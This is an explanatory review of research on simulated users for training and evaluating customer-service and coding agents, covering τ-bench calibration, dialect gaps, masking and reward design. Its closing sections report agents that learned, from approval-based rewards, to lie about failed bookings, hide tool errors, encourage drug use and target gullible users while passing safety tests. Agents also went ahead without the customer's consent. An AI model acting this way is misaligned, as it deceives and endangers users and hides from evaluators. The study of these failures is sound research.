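The two results are compatible because the studies used different agents and one study selected tasks to cover every level of difficulty equally. The choice of simulator also matters. When Seshadri and colleagues ran all the retail tasks with four models as the customer, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking in between. This gap of about 9 points could change which of two agents looks better if their developers used different simulators. So most simulators probably make τ-bench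 easier on average, but a developer can't assume this for a particular simulator or task.

Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than conversations with simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures and the user alone for 40.0%. With people, they blamed the agent alone for 24.5% and the user alone for 62.2%. An agent that trains with simulated customers may therefore get too little practice at noticing when a customer has left something out or misunderstood a question.

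But some of the participants' mistakes may be a product of the experiment. A participant has to read about a stranger's order and remember that, for example, the thermostat matters more than the keyboard, whereas a real customer already knows this. The higher rate of user error shows that people follow written instructions less exactly than GPT-4o does, but that doesn't necessarily mean they are more confusing when they pursue their own goals.

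The easy tasks may be the greater problem for GRPO. In the three countries outside the United States, simulation consistently overestimated success on tasks with simulated success rates of 80% and 100%. An agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task it always completes in simulation, even though real people still run into failures on that task.

### Differences by dialect, age and country

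Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most combinations of age and dialect or country. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The table gives the agent's success rate with the American groups (in per cent) and the calibration error of the same GPT-4o simulator (in percentage points).

| Age | Success, Standard American English | Success, African American Vernacular English | Calibration error, Standard American English | Calibration error, African American Vernacular English |
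|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.6 | 39.4 | 11.7 | 20.3 |
| 18–34 | 49.2 | 41.0 | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2 | 39.9 | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1 | 33.4 | 14.5 | 20.5 |

The 11-point gap between the two American groups is the best supported of these results. It remained statistically significant (p < 0.001) after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent also took the right action with the wrong details, such as a different item or payment method, in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English.

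The study can't show that dialect caused the gap. One group was all White and the other all Black, so any other difference between them could have contributed. Messages from the two groups were almost equally long and equally polite. A stronger test would give the agent the same requests written in both dialects.

Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap reached 19 points. Only 22 of these participants spoke African American Vernacular English, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap was still statistically significant.

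Participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria were all aged 18 to 34. The agent succeeded 46.2% of the time in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria. These differences were small and could easily be chance. Calibration error was 18.9 points for Indian participants, 15.6 for Kenyans and 17.6 for Nigerians.

Calibration error was highest for speakers of African American Vernacular English, partly because their success rate was lower and the simulated rate is the same for everyone. Even so, a developer who trained or tested an agent with this simulator would see results closest to those of White Americans. Training wouldn't correct failures that occur mainly with other customers, because the simulated customer rarely produces them.

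For speakers of Standard American English, the real and simulated averages were within a point of each other, but the calibration error was still 11.7. As in the worked example, errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the average.

### What people thought of the agent

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed the task and what it was like to deal with. Language models answered the same survey about the same conversations. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined most closely, rated the experience much more generously than people did. Its ratings averaged 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale for whether the agent felt human-like, more than half the scale's range. They were 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again. But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had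 completed the task.

Simulated users' leniency matters most when their ratings serve as the agent's reward. If they rate nearly every conversation as pleasant, the agent can't learn from those ratings which ones annoyed people.

The participants also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic score. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that scored 1. The association between the two verdicts was just 0.168, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Participants' ratings for efficiency, smoothness and the other aspects of the experience were nearly the same for both scores.

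Participants' verdicts are not always right. A customer may be happy with a refund that the shop's rules forbid, or fail to notice that the money went to the wrong card. The program can detect both errors, but many of its answer keys are wrong, especially in the airline tasks. The two verdicts also sometimes measure different things. The program can give an agent full marks for correctly refusing a request, even though the customer didn't get what she wanted. It gave full marks 81% of the time when participants reported that a rule had prevented the agent from helping and that the agent had explained this clearly.

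### Asking the simulator to act more like a person

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct these differences by listing them in the simulator's prompt, but the results got worse. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

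Some habits improved. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, still above the human rate of 11%, and the simulator put a smaller share of its words into the first two messages. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7%, close to the human rate of 6%, to 13%. Emotional language fell from 1.3% of messages to 0.7%, even though the simulator was prompted to show frustration. The use of dashes rose to 73%.

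This was one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might work. The result still suggests that a simulator's habits are linked in ways a developer can't easily predict. Telling it to sound unsure may have more effect than intended, and telling it to get annoyed may have none.

Seshadri and colleagues tried a narrower change to the prompt, asking the simulated user to use polite words at most once or twice in a conversation. Calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, 6.2 for Indian participants and 4.2 for Kenyans, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English and 1.0 for Nigerians. The agent's overall success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of three conversations out of 90. With so few runs, some of these shifts might have appeared without any change to the prompt.

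The researchers also gave the simulator a name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. Calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians. They saw no obvious difference in how the simulated customers from the three countries wrote. It is hard to see why a Kenyan name would make a simulator worse at representing Kenyans, so chance is a likely explanation here too.

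### A deliberately bad shopping assistant

A simulator can match people's average behaviour with a good agent and still react wrongly to a bad one. This is a serious flaw for training, because an agent makes mistakes early on and has to learn from users' reactions. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, tested this at Google with two shopping assistants, one of them helpful. The other misread keywords, returned to questions the shopper had already answered and added irrelevant "fun facts". The researchers also made its product search worse.

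Paid participants looked for clothes and shoes as if shopping for themselves, which is closer to real use than acting out a written errand. They didn't know whether they had the good assistant or the bad one. The 897 participants produced 4,146 conversations, about a fifth of them with the bad assistant, and then reported how they had felt at each turn. Average frustration was 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one. Average satisfaction was 0.23 with the bad assistant, compared with 0.38 with the good one. People were somewhat less likely to accept a recommendation from the bad assistant, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

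Meshi and colleagues then tested three simulators. The first had only a prompt telling it that its mood would probably worsen if it made no progress and that it could leave if annoyed. It remained "unnaturally polite and patient" with the bad assistant, according to Google's own summary, also called *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026). The other two drew on real conversations, one by retrieving similar examples at each turn and one through further training. Although those conversations came only from people who had used the good assistant, both simulators became more frustrated with the bad one, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations.

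The simulated users were still far from human in some respects. The researchers measured the largest gap between the simulated and human distributions of each behaviour, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. For the number of turns with the bad assistant, the gap was 0.87 for the prompted simulator, 0.65 for the one with retrieved examples and 0.44 for the trained one. Two groups of people who used the good assistant differed by only 0.03. The trained simulator was much closer to people in accepting recommendations, with a gap of 0.02 compared with 0.20 for the prompted one.

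The frustration scores for simulators may be unreliable because another language model inferred them from the text. Its ratings of real conversations correlated only weakly with participants' own reports, at about 0.17. Human observers did no better, at 0.12. People often seem to be frustrated without showing it in writing. Training with a simulator that expresses frustration in its messages would therefore teach an agent to rely on cues that many real customers don't give.

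### What measures of realism can miss

Meshi and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell human conversations from simulated ones. It gave the simulated conversations an average 0.004 probability of being human, and the simulators that drew on real conversations were no harder to detect than the prompted one. A much simpler program using only words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. But a classifier can succeed by detecting perfect spelling, so its success doesn't show that the simulator would train an agent badly.

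Conversely, a simulator can have realistic averages while individual customers ask for the wrong things. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) sabotaged simulated users in ten ways, such as replacing their goal, removing requirements, making them stop early or telling them to approve broken work. They then checked whether existing quality measures scored these users lower. Three sets of measures each detected only five or six of the ten faults, and their combined scores even favoured the users that approved broken work.

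Another sabotaged version of the simulated user favoured one particular agent. With a cut-off that admitted 5% of the biased samples, the User-Sim study's measures kept only 10% of the normal ones, while new measures from Zhou, Hsu and their co-workers kept 98%. The new measures also detected all ten faults, though the same researchers chose the faults and designed the measures. When they compared six simulators using 351 real work sessions, no simulator came first at all three of ranking agents, matching people's overall habits and preserving what each person wanted.

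### Real users who disagree with the assistant

Records of ordinary chatbot use avoid the problem of paid participants playing roles. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses WildChat conversations in which a user stated a position and the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed it, and compares the real user's next message with what a simulator wrote at the same point. It also tests much newer simulators than the other studies do.

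Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back when the assistant challenged their opinion and 8.2% when it endorsed their opinion. The main simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, so it argued more than people did, unlike the agreeable simulated customers in the τ-bench studies. Claude Opus 5.5 adjusted to the assistant's stance much as people did, but it also argued more than they did, pushing back 43.4% of the time when challenged and 23.6% when endorsed. Whether simulators are too agreeable seems to depend on the model and on whether the user is running an errand or defending an opinion.

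Whether Luna objected depended mostly on whether the assistant was right, as judged by another language model. When the assistant endorsed a position, Luna objected 16.2% of the time if the position was correct and 58.1% if it was incorrect. People objected 7.2% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

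These figures have weaknesses. A model from Luna's own family made the main judgments of correctness, and no person labelled the replies. Luna also often answered a challenge with something like "I meant", and if all such replies count as pushback, Luna and people no longer differ in how they respond to the assistant's stance. These weaknesses less easily explain the result for mistaken endorsements. Luna corrected its own user's claim in 10 of a sample of 20 such conversations, and no real user did.

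Luna would often complain when an agent training with it agreed with a false claim, but a person who believes the claim has no reason to.

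## Training tool-using agents with difficult or varied users

An agent can't learn to ask for missing facts from a simulated customer who volunteers all of them. Suppose the customer wants a table on Sunday and says so in her first message. In two of four rollouts the agent still asks which day she wants, and in the other two it books immediately. All four bookings are correct, so each rollout earns a reward of 1. Every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero, and GRPO makes the agent neither more nor less likely to ask.

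If one rollout fails for an unrelated reason, such as a mistyped phone number, it gets an advantage of −1.73 and each success gets +0.58. But the failed rollout is as likely to include a question as not, so the effect on how often the agent asks questions averages out over many groups.

Now suppose the agent makes the same choices as before, but the customer doesn't give the day until the agent asks for it. The two rollouts in which the agent asks end in a booking for Sunday and earn 1. In the other two, the agent guesses Saturday and earns 0. As with Mia Li's four rollouts, the successes get an advantage of +1 and the failures −1, so GRPO now favours asking.

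This works only if the agent already asks some of the time. If it asks in 5% of its attempts, all four rollouts will be guesses 81% of the time (0.95⁴). With eight rollouts per task, this falls to 66%. When all the guesses are wrong, the rewards are equal again and the agent learns nothing. A customer who never reveals the day, whatever the agent asks, can't teach it to ask either.

### Practice with varied partners

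By this argument, developers should train agents with simulated customers who leave out information, or with a mixture of customers, so that the agents can't rely on the habits of one. Bao and colleagues cite domain randomisation as a precedent. In this long-used robotics method, researchers randomly vary a simulation so that what a robot learns there carries over to the real world.

*Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (2024) describes how Schatzmann and colleagues trained a dialogue system with an agenda-based simulator. It mentions another study that used PPO to train systems with different simulators and compared the results.

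### Agents trained on masked replies

Bao and colleagues tested the remedy by changing only how much of the customer's reply reaches the agent. Their software splits each reply into sentences and randomly replaces some of them with the word "inaudible", but it never masks the opening message. A customer might use three sentences to ask to return a water bottle, give her order number and request a refund to her original card, and the agent might receive only the first and last. The simulator still receives its complete reply, with no indication of what the agent missed.

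They chose masking because instructing a simulator to be vague can also change the simulated user's goals and behavior. Using a smaller model as the customer didn't reliably change the difficulty. In an early trial with two sizes of simulator, after four passes through the tasks each agent did better with the simulator it had trained with, but this pattern had disappeared after eight passes.

The main experiment used ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions, and the retail tasks of τ²-bench. The researchers trained some agents with clear replies and others with replies in which each sentence had a 20% or 40% chance of being masked. Two more agents trained with a mixture of masking rates or a gradually rising rate. The table gives the success rates of the 4-billion-parameter agents in per cent. "Masked" means a 40% masking rate during the test.

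| Customer in training | τ²-bench, clear | τ²-bench, masked | ToolWOZ, clear | ToolWOZ, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Clear | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% masked | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 40% masked | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |
| Mixture of 0, 20 and 40% | 51.0 | 43.1 | 86.1 | 77.8 |
| Rising from 0 to 40% | 52.9 | 42.2 | 86.5 | 75.4 |

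On τ²-bench with masked customers, the agent trained at the 40% rate scored 2.0 points lower than the agent trained with clear customers. Masking lowered its score by 7.8 points, compared with 12.7 for the other agent, but it started from a lower score, so the smaller drop may not mean it was more robust.

The mixture scored highest in both masked columns, beating clear training by 1.9 and 3.2 points. These gains are too small to rely on. Each τ²-bench score comes from 102 conversations, which gives a standard error of about 5 points if the conversations are independent. Results also vary between training runs, and three runs of one configuration with the 2-billion-parameter agent differed by up to 6.1 points on ToolWOZ.

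The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. On τ²-bench, there are signs that constant masking did harm. Across different checkpoints and test conditions, the masked-trained 4-billion-parameter agents scored below the clear-trained one in 22 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 7.2 points. But all 24 comparisons come from three training runs, and on the same tasks the smaller agent scored higher after training at the 40% rate than after clear training, and lower after training at the 20% rate.

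### Why more questions didn't help

One reason masking didn't help is that the agent was already asking for missing details, which is the behavior masking should have taught it according to the example with four rollouts. Bao and colleagues tracked details such as order numbers and email addresses through 5,210 masked training conversations on τ²-bench. When masking removed a detail, the agent asked for it 76% of the time. The agent recovered 94% of the missing details, mostly because the customer repeated them. Recovering a detail took 1.4 extra turns but didn't lower the reward. Conversations where a detail was never recovered scored 28.9 points lower, but they made up only 2.8% of the total, so they explain less than one point of the 12.7-point loss.

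On ToolWOZ, the researchers warned the agent that replies might be incomplete and told it to ask the customer to repeat herself. The agent then asked five times as often after a masked reply. Its success with masked customers rose by 1.9 points without training and fell by 1.2 points after clear training, but both changes were within noise.

They also copied 150 ToolWOZ conversations at a point where masking seemed to have removed something important, and continued each copy in several ways. Restoring the customer's words raised the reward by 11.0 points. Asking the customer once to repeat them recovered 4.5 of those points, while asking after every masked reply recovered only 1.3. Telling the agent which booking details were missing recovered 1.5.

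A later audit found that in 39 of the 150 conversations, masking had removed no required booking detail. In the 105 that the researchers had labelled correctly, restoring the masked words gained 11.8 points and asking once gained 3.0. This weakens the case for a well-timed question, though asking once still gained more than constant asking had across the full set.

The small agents also seem to have had trouble recognising what information they lacked. When the researchers asked them which booking details the customer hadn't given, they listed 62–65% of the missing details, but also 53–58% of the ones they had already received. The much larger gpt-oss-120b listed 75% of the missing details and 2% of the ones it had received. Some of the labels behind these figures were wrong, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a larger agent might learn more from masked customers than the small agents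 did.

Rewarding the agent for recovering missing information didn't work either. The researchers tried two versions of a 0.1 bonus, one for any attempt at recovery and one only for success. The bonus changed the comparison between rollouts in just 6.6% of groups in the first version and 1.9% in the second. In the first version, 36% of the bonuses went to routine questions after the opening message.

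Training with clear customers also made the agent more likely to act without seeing the customer's consent, an effect the benchmark's score doesn't show. When masking removed the customer's "yes" to a proposed change on τ²-bench, the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with clear customers, it went ahead 78% of the time. In training, the customer's answer always arrived and the program checked only the final database, so the agent had no reason to learn to wait for the "yes" itself.

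### Credit for individual turns

Bao and colleagues propose STAGPO (State-Grouped Policy Optimization), which also compares individual turns so that every turn in a rollout doesn't get the same credit. Before each action, the agent writes a hidden note of what the task needs from the customer, what is missing and what it has tried. A program then groups turns from different rollouts of a task if their notes describe the same situation. On ToolWOZ, situations count as the same if they share the pending booking, the kinds of details known and the type of result from the last tool call.

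If *A* is the usual advantage of the whole rollout, *r* its reward and *k* the number of turns left, then

advantage of a turn = A + (0.95^k × r − m) / σ

Here *m* is the average of 0.95^k × r over the turns in the group, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for the task. The factor of 0.95 favours turns that lead to success sooner.

Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed, so σ is 0.5 and the usual advantages are +1 and −1. In three of the rollouts, the agent reaches a point where it knows the area, cuisine and party size for a restaurant booking but not the day. In two of these, it asks a question and succeeds three and five turns later, so the discounted rewards are 0.95³ = 0.86 and 0.95⁵ = 0.77. In the third, it tries to book without a day and eventually fails, so the discounted reward is 0. The average of the three is 0.54. The two questions get advantages of about +1.63 and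 +1.46, and the premature booking gets −2.09. Under GRPO, they would get +1, +1 and −1, like every other turn in their rollouts.

The STAGPO agents also had the advantage of a cold start, in which they first imitated 33 of their own successful conversations. The next table therefore compares only agents that began with a cold start, and shows their success rates (%) on ToolWOZ with 40% masking.

| Agent and customer in training | GRPO | STAGPO |
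|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, clear | 67.1 | 72.9 |
| 2 billion parameters, 40% masked | 62.5 | 76.8 |
| 4 billion parameters, clear | 80.6 | 80.8 |
| 4 billion parameters, 40% masked | 77.2 | 81.5 |

Masked training lowered the scores by 4.6 and 3.4 points with GRPO but raised them by 3.9 and 0.7 points with STAGPO. This fits the idea that masking makes success depend more on luck, and that the agent gets credit for that luck when the whole rollout receives a single score. But the larger agent's results are single runs, and STAGPO gave it almost no advantage after clear training.

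The cold start matters a lot. Without it, the smaller agent reached only 67.1% with STAGPO, compared with 72.0% with GRPO. Grouping the turns seems to matter more than writing the notes, because an agent that wrote notes but was trained with ordinary GRPO reached 60.1%. On τ²-bench, where the STAGPO training also gave partial credit for failed conversations, the smaller agent scored only one point higher with STAGPO than with GRPO from the same cold start.

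Masking resembles a bad phone line more than a reticent person. The customer has already said what the agent needs and is willing to repeat it, and the word "inaudible" marks each gap. Someone who doesn't want to discuss her budget, or doesn't realise that it matters, gives the agent no such sign that information is missing. A poor result from masked training therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from practice with people who are vague, secretive or mistaken. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and didn't test their agents with human users.

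### Rewards for asking

A developer can also reward a useful question directly, instead of waiting for it to affect the outcome. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents eight environments, several of which do this. In the travel environment, a question about the user's preferences earns a reward of 0.2, while one that is too vague earns nothing. In other environments, the agent has to persuade someone, work out a hidden rule for numbers, or solve a mystery story by asking questions. One environment uses the tasks from τ-bench.

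The researchers trained agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters in five of the environments and kept three for testing. They compared scoring a rollout by the sum of its rewards with scoring it by a discounted sum, which multiplies the reward on turn *t* by 0.8^(t−1). Discounting raised the 8-billion-parameter agent's average score from 0.51 to 0.57 and the smaller agent's from 0.47 to 0.53.

When the simulated customer is obliging, discounting can train the agent not to ask questions. Suppose a correct booking earns 1 on the first turn, or 0.8 on the second if the agent asks a needless question first. With two rollouts of each kind, GRPO gives the rollouts with a question an advantage of −1 and the immediate bookings +1, although all four succeed. A reward of 0.2 for the question would exactly offset the delay, so the size of such rewards largely determines whether the agent learns to ask.

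The agents improved most in the environments where they had trained. The 4-billion-parameter agent's travel score, for example, rose from 0.14 to 0.51. Its score rose only from 1.74 to 1.81 in the environment that most directly tests clarifying questions, which was one of the three kept for testing. The best model in the comparison reached only 1.90, so there may have been little room to improve.

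Qian and colleagues also found that training levelled off early unless the agents first imitated conversations in which GPT-4o played both sides, a stage known as a cold start. If an agent rarely asks a useful question, GRPO has few successful examples to reinforce, as in the 5% case above.

The effect of the choice of simulator was less clear. The researchers estimated that one training run could need about 4 million replies from the simulated user, so they mostly used the open model Qwen3-32B. Agents trained with GPT-4o as the user generally scored higher, but GPT-4o also simulated the user in the test, so the agents' familiarity with it may explain some of the difference.

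Five computer-science PhD students then replaced the simulator in two guessing games. The 4-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 0.61 to 0.78 in one and from 0.18 to 0.30 in the other. The students were told not to reveal the answers, but they sometimes gave hints where GPT-4o would have replied only "yes", "no" or "maybe". In this case people were easier to work with than the simulator. The test didn't include an untrained agent, so it can't show how much the training helped with people.

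### Simulators taught to be difficult

*MIMESIS* used the same eight environments with a different simulated user, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on human conversations. The simulator was rewarded for 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as hiding its criteria for judging the result, gradually changing its requirements and not cooperating with clarifying questions. The behaviour had to come at a suitable moment and fit the facts of the scenario. For example, the simulator could withhold only information its character had.

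They then trained one agent with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5, and tested both with nine simulators that neither had encountered. The first agent averaged 29.54 and the second 26.10, and the first scored higher with every simulator, by 1.46 to 4.55 points. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored lower even when GPT-5.6 played the user, so familiarity with a model family doesn't explain the difference.

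A third agent received finer-grained feedback. After each reply, a coaching model read the simulator's private reasoning and next message, then wrote a note on how the reply could have been better. Training then favoured the words that became more likely when the note was added to the agent's model's input. This raised the average to 31.09. Like STAGPO, this method gives credit within a conversation as well as for its outcome.

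These results are more encouraging than those from masking, but they don't show that difficulty caused the gain. Besides the 13 behaviours, the simulator differs from GPT-5.5 in size, writing style and training on human conversations. All nine test users were language models, so an agent that does better with them may not do better with people.

Tests with people provide stronger support. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) kept each simulated user's goal fixed but varied how the user behaved. Its system repeatedly revises programs that generate personas, favouring programs whose personas have conversations that look human and cover a wide range of human behaviour. In 239 conversations with people, agents trained with these simulated users had 23.4% better task success than a baseline and took 45.2% fewer unwanted actions.

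This result is the best evidence here that training agents with varied simulated users helps real users. The system selected personas for realism and variety, so the result supports training with a broad range of plausible people more than making simulated customers more difficult. It also fits the earlier finding by Shim and colleagues that training a small agent to imitate successful conversations with difficult customers helped it handle customers who wanted unavailable services.

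### Vague requests and personal preferences

Coding tasks usually come with a precise description, so an agent can often finish one without asking questions. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite such descriptions as vague requests. The simulated user has the precise version and can use it to answer the agent's questions. Unlike a masked reply, the vague request doesn't show what is missing.

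Each simulated user also has one of 20 preferences about how the agent should communicate, such as asking questions only at the beginning or using a particular format. Training used 12 of them and left eight for testing. The reward has three parts:

R = task score + question score + preference score

The question score adds 0.05 if the user can answer every question from the precise description. It subtracts 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require extra work, such as reading code. This penalizes the agent for bothering the user, which τ-bench's reward does not do. However, the researchers limit the total to between 0 and 1 before comparing rollouts, so an agent that already scores 0 loses nothing by asking more bad questions.

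They trained a 36-billion-parameter agent to find the parts of a program that needed changing and to research questions in documents, with GPT-5-Nano playing the user. The table gives the agent's scores, out of 100, on the vague programming tasks. The second column shows how often it kept the user's effort low, and the third shows how often it followed the user's preference when it asked a question.

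| Reward in training | Task | Low effort | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 |
| Task score only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 |
| All three parts | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 |

Rewarding only the task produced an agent that was just as good at finding the code but followed preferences less often than before training. With all three parts of the reward, the agent went from asking questions on half the vague requests to asking on all of them, and it still seldom asked about precise ones. When the researchers removed the question score, the agent asked more and more questions that the user couldn't answer or had to research. The agent therefore learned to ask from the vague requests, but it needed the question score to learn which questions were worth asking.

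The skill carried over to other simulated users. With four different models simulating the user, the task score stayed between 54.66 and 58.06. On the harder job of finding the code and fixing it, success rose from 29% to about 36% with vague requests but fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%, with precise ones.

Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with the agents on 100 coding tasks. Participants gave the trained agent an overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. They judged that the trained agent asked about the right number of questions in 79% of cases. Training seems to have made the agent more pleasant to work with, but the share of problems it solved rose only from 70.0% to 71.0%. GPT-5 solved 85%.

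The participants were unusually well prepared, because they could see the full problem description and a correct solution. Even so, some complained of excessive or generic questions, and of an agent that repeated itself when they couldn't supply a detail. The trained agent had asked almost no questions that took effort to answer in the simulation, but it asked people more of them than the other two agents did. GPT-5-Nano had classified which questions were easy during training, and people didn't always find those questions easy to answer.

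## When the simulated user's approval is the reward

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-Nano's assessment of the agent's questions was only part of the reward. Other researchers use the simulated user's approval as the whole reward, measured by a rating, an emotion score or a purchase.

Suppose an agent tries to book a flight, but the booking tool returns an error the agent can't fix. The agent can report the failure or claim that the flight is booked. An outcome check like τ-bench's gives both replies 0, because it finds no booking in the records. A separate judge that can see the tool's error can penalize the false claim. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge in this way, scoring each turn to discourage deception. But the simulated user sees only the agent's messages, so if the user's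 rating is the reward, the false claim will probably earn more than reporting the failure.

Approval is attractive as a reward because it covers things that databases don't record, such as whether the user felt rushed. Companies also have commercial reasons to use it, since real users' ratings cost nothing to collect and satisfied users come back. But an agent can raise a user's rating either by serving her well or by changing what she believes, feels or wants, and training reinforces whichever works.

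An agent can also persuade a judge, because the judge reads what the agent writes. But the agent usually knows nothing about the judge, whereas a user reveals a lot about herself as she talks, so the agent can adapt its persuasion to her.

### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of how far an agent can go to win approval. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose earlier safety training kept it from behaving harmfully in nearly all of the test situations.

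In each round of training, the agent talked with simulated users, and a language model took the user's point of view and rated the agent's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then updated the agent with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which can learn from separate good and bad examples rather than pairs of answers to the same message. They repeated these rounds until the ratings stopped rising.

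| Setting | The user's situation | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Feels tempted by a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a flight, room, table or event ticket, but the tool returns an error | Hide the error or discourage the booking |
| Advice | Can't decide whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
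| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political leaning | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In the therapy setting, a pharmacist with a gambling problem said she was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained agent called this "a temporary loan" and praised her for being proactive.

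The booking agent learned three ways to avoid the low ratings that came with admitting an error. It could falsely say that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if it had never called the tool, or make the user doubt the plan, for example by asking whether she wanted to visit New York in this weather. A real traveller would discover the lie at the airport at the latest, but only after rating the agent.

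The skill also carried over between settings. An agent trained only on giving advice consistently lied about bookings when the researchers tested it on booking tasks.

Williams and colleagues got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. A much larger model might retain more of its safety training, but it might also be better at working out what each user wants to hear.

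### When only two users in a hundred are gameable

In these first experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. For the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also tested mixed populations in which only some users were gameable, meaning that harmful or deceptive behaviour could lead them to give positive feedback. The agent received notes on each user's character, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

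Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the agent learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. In the clearest example, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine asked an agent trained with 10% gameable users whether to take some to get through his shifts. The agent told him to take it when the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but suggested exercise or meditation when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

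An invented example shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose ordinary users rate honest advice 8 out of 10 and flattery 3, while gameable users rate honest advice 3 and flattery 9.

| Agent's behaviour | Ordinary users (98%) | Gameable users (2%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 8 | 3 | 7.90 |
| Flatters everyone | 3 | 9 | 3.12 |
| Flatters only gameable users | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

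Flattering only the gameable users raises the average by 0.12 points, or about 1.5%. A developer could easily miss so small a change, but GRPO compares replies within a group, so the effect on training doesn't depend on the overall average. A group of four replies to a gameable user might contain one flattering reply that earns 9 and three honest ones that earn 3. The flattering reply then gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single success in four attempts at any other task. With an ordinary user, the one flattering reply would get −1.73. Because gameable users are rare, flattery seldom gets the positive advantage, but their rarity doesn't make that advantage any smaller.

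Training on the best and worst sixteenths of conversations also selects those with gameable users. In a batch of 160 conversations with the ratings above, about three would involve such users. Each of those three would rank among the ten worst if the agent replied honestly and among the ten best if it flattered the user.

To do this, the agent has to tell the two groups apart. Williams and colleagues tested several kinds of clue on a population in which half the users were gameable. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the agent learned to target the gameable users faster than when the notes called them gullible. When the clues in the user's message were subtle, the agent struggled in conversations with one reply but had no trouble in those with two. When the opening messages were identical, it behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and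 20% of the others.

Such mistakes matter much more when gameable users are rare. In the invented example, flattering a gameable user gains 6 points and flattering an ordinary user loses 5, so flattery gains points on average only if the chance that the user is gameable is above 5/11, or about 45%. Suppose 90% of gameable users and 5% of ordinary users show a certain clue. If 2% of 1,000 users are gameable, 18 gameable and 49 ordinary users would show it. Only 27% of the users with the clue would be gameable, so the agent would score higher by staying honest with all of them. The result with 2% gameable users therefore depends on clues as reliable as the ones in those notes.

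### Repairs that helped and repairs that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety-training data into every round. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, the agent remained nearly as harmful in the therapy setting. But its scores improved on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), which made it look safer than it was.

Those tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway, because a test won't trigger the behaviour if it never presents the clue. Agents trained with only gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and with 2% gameable users the difference disappeared.

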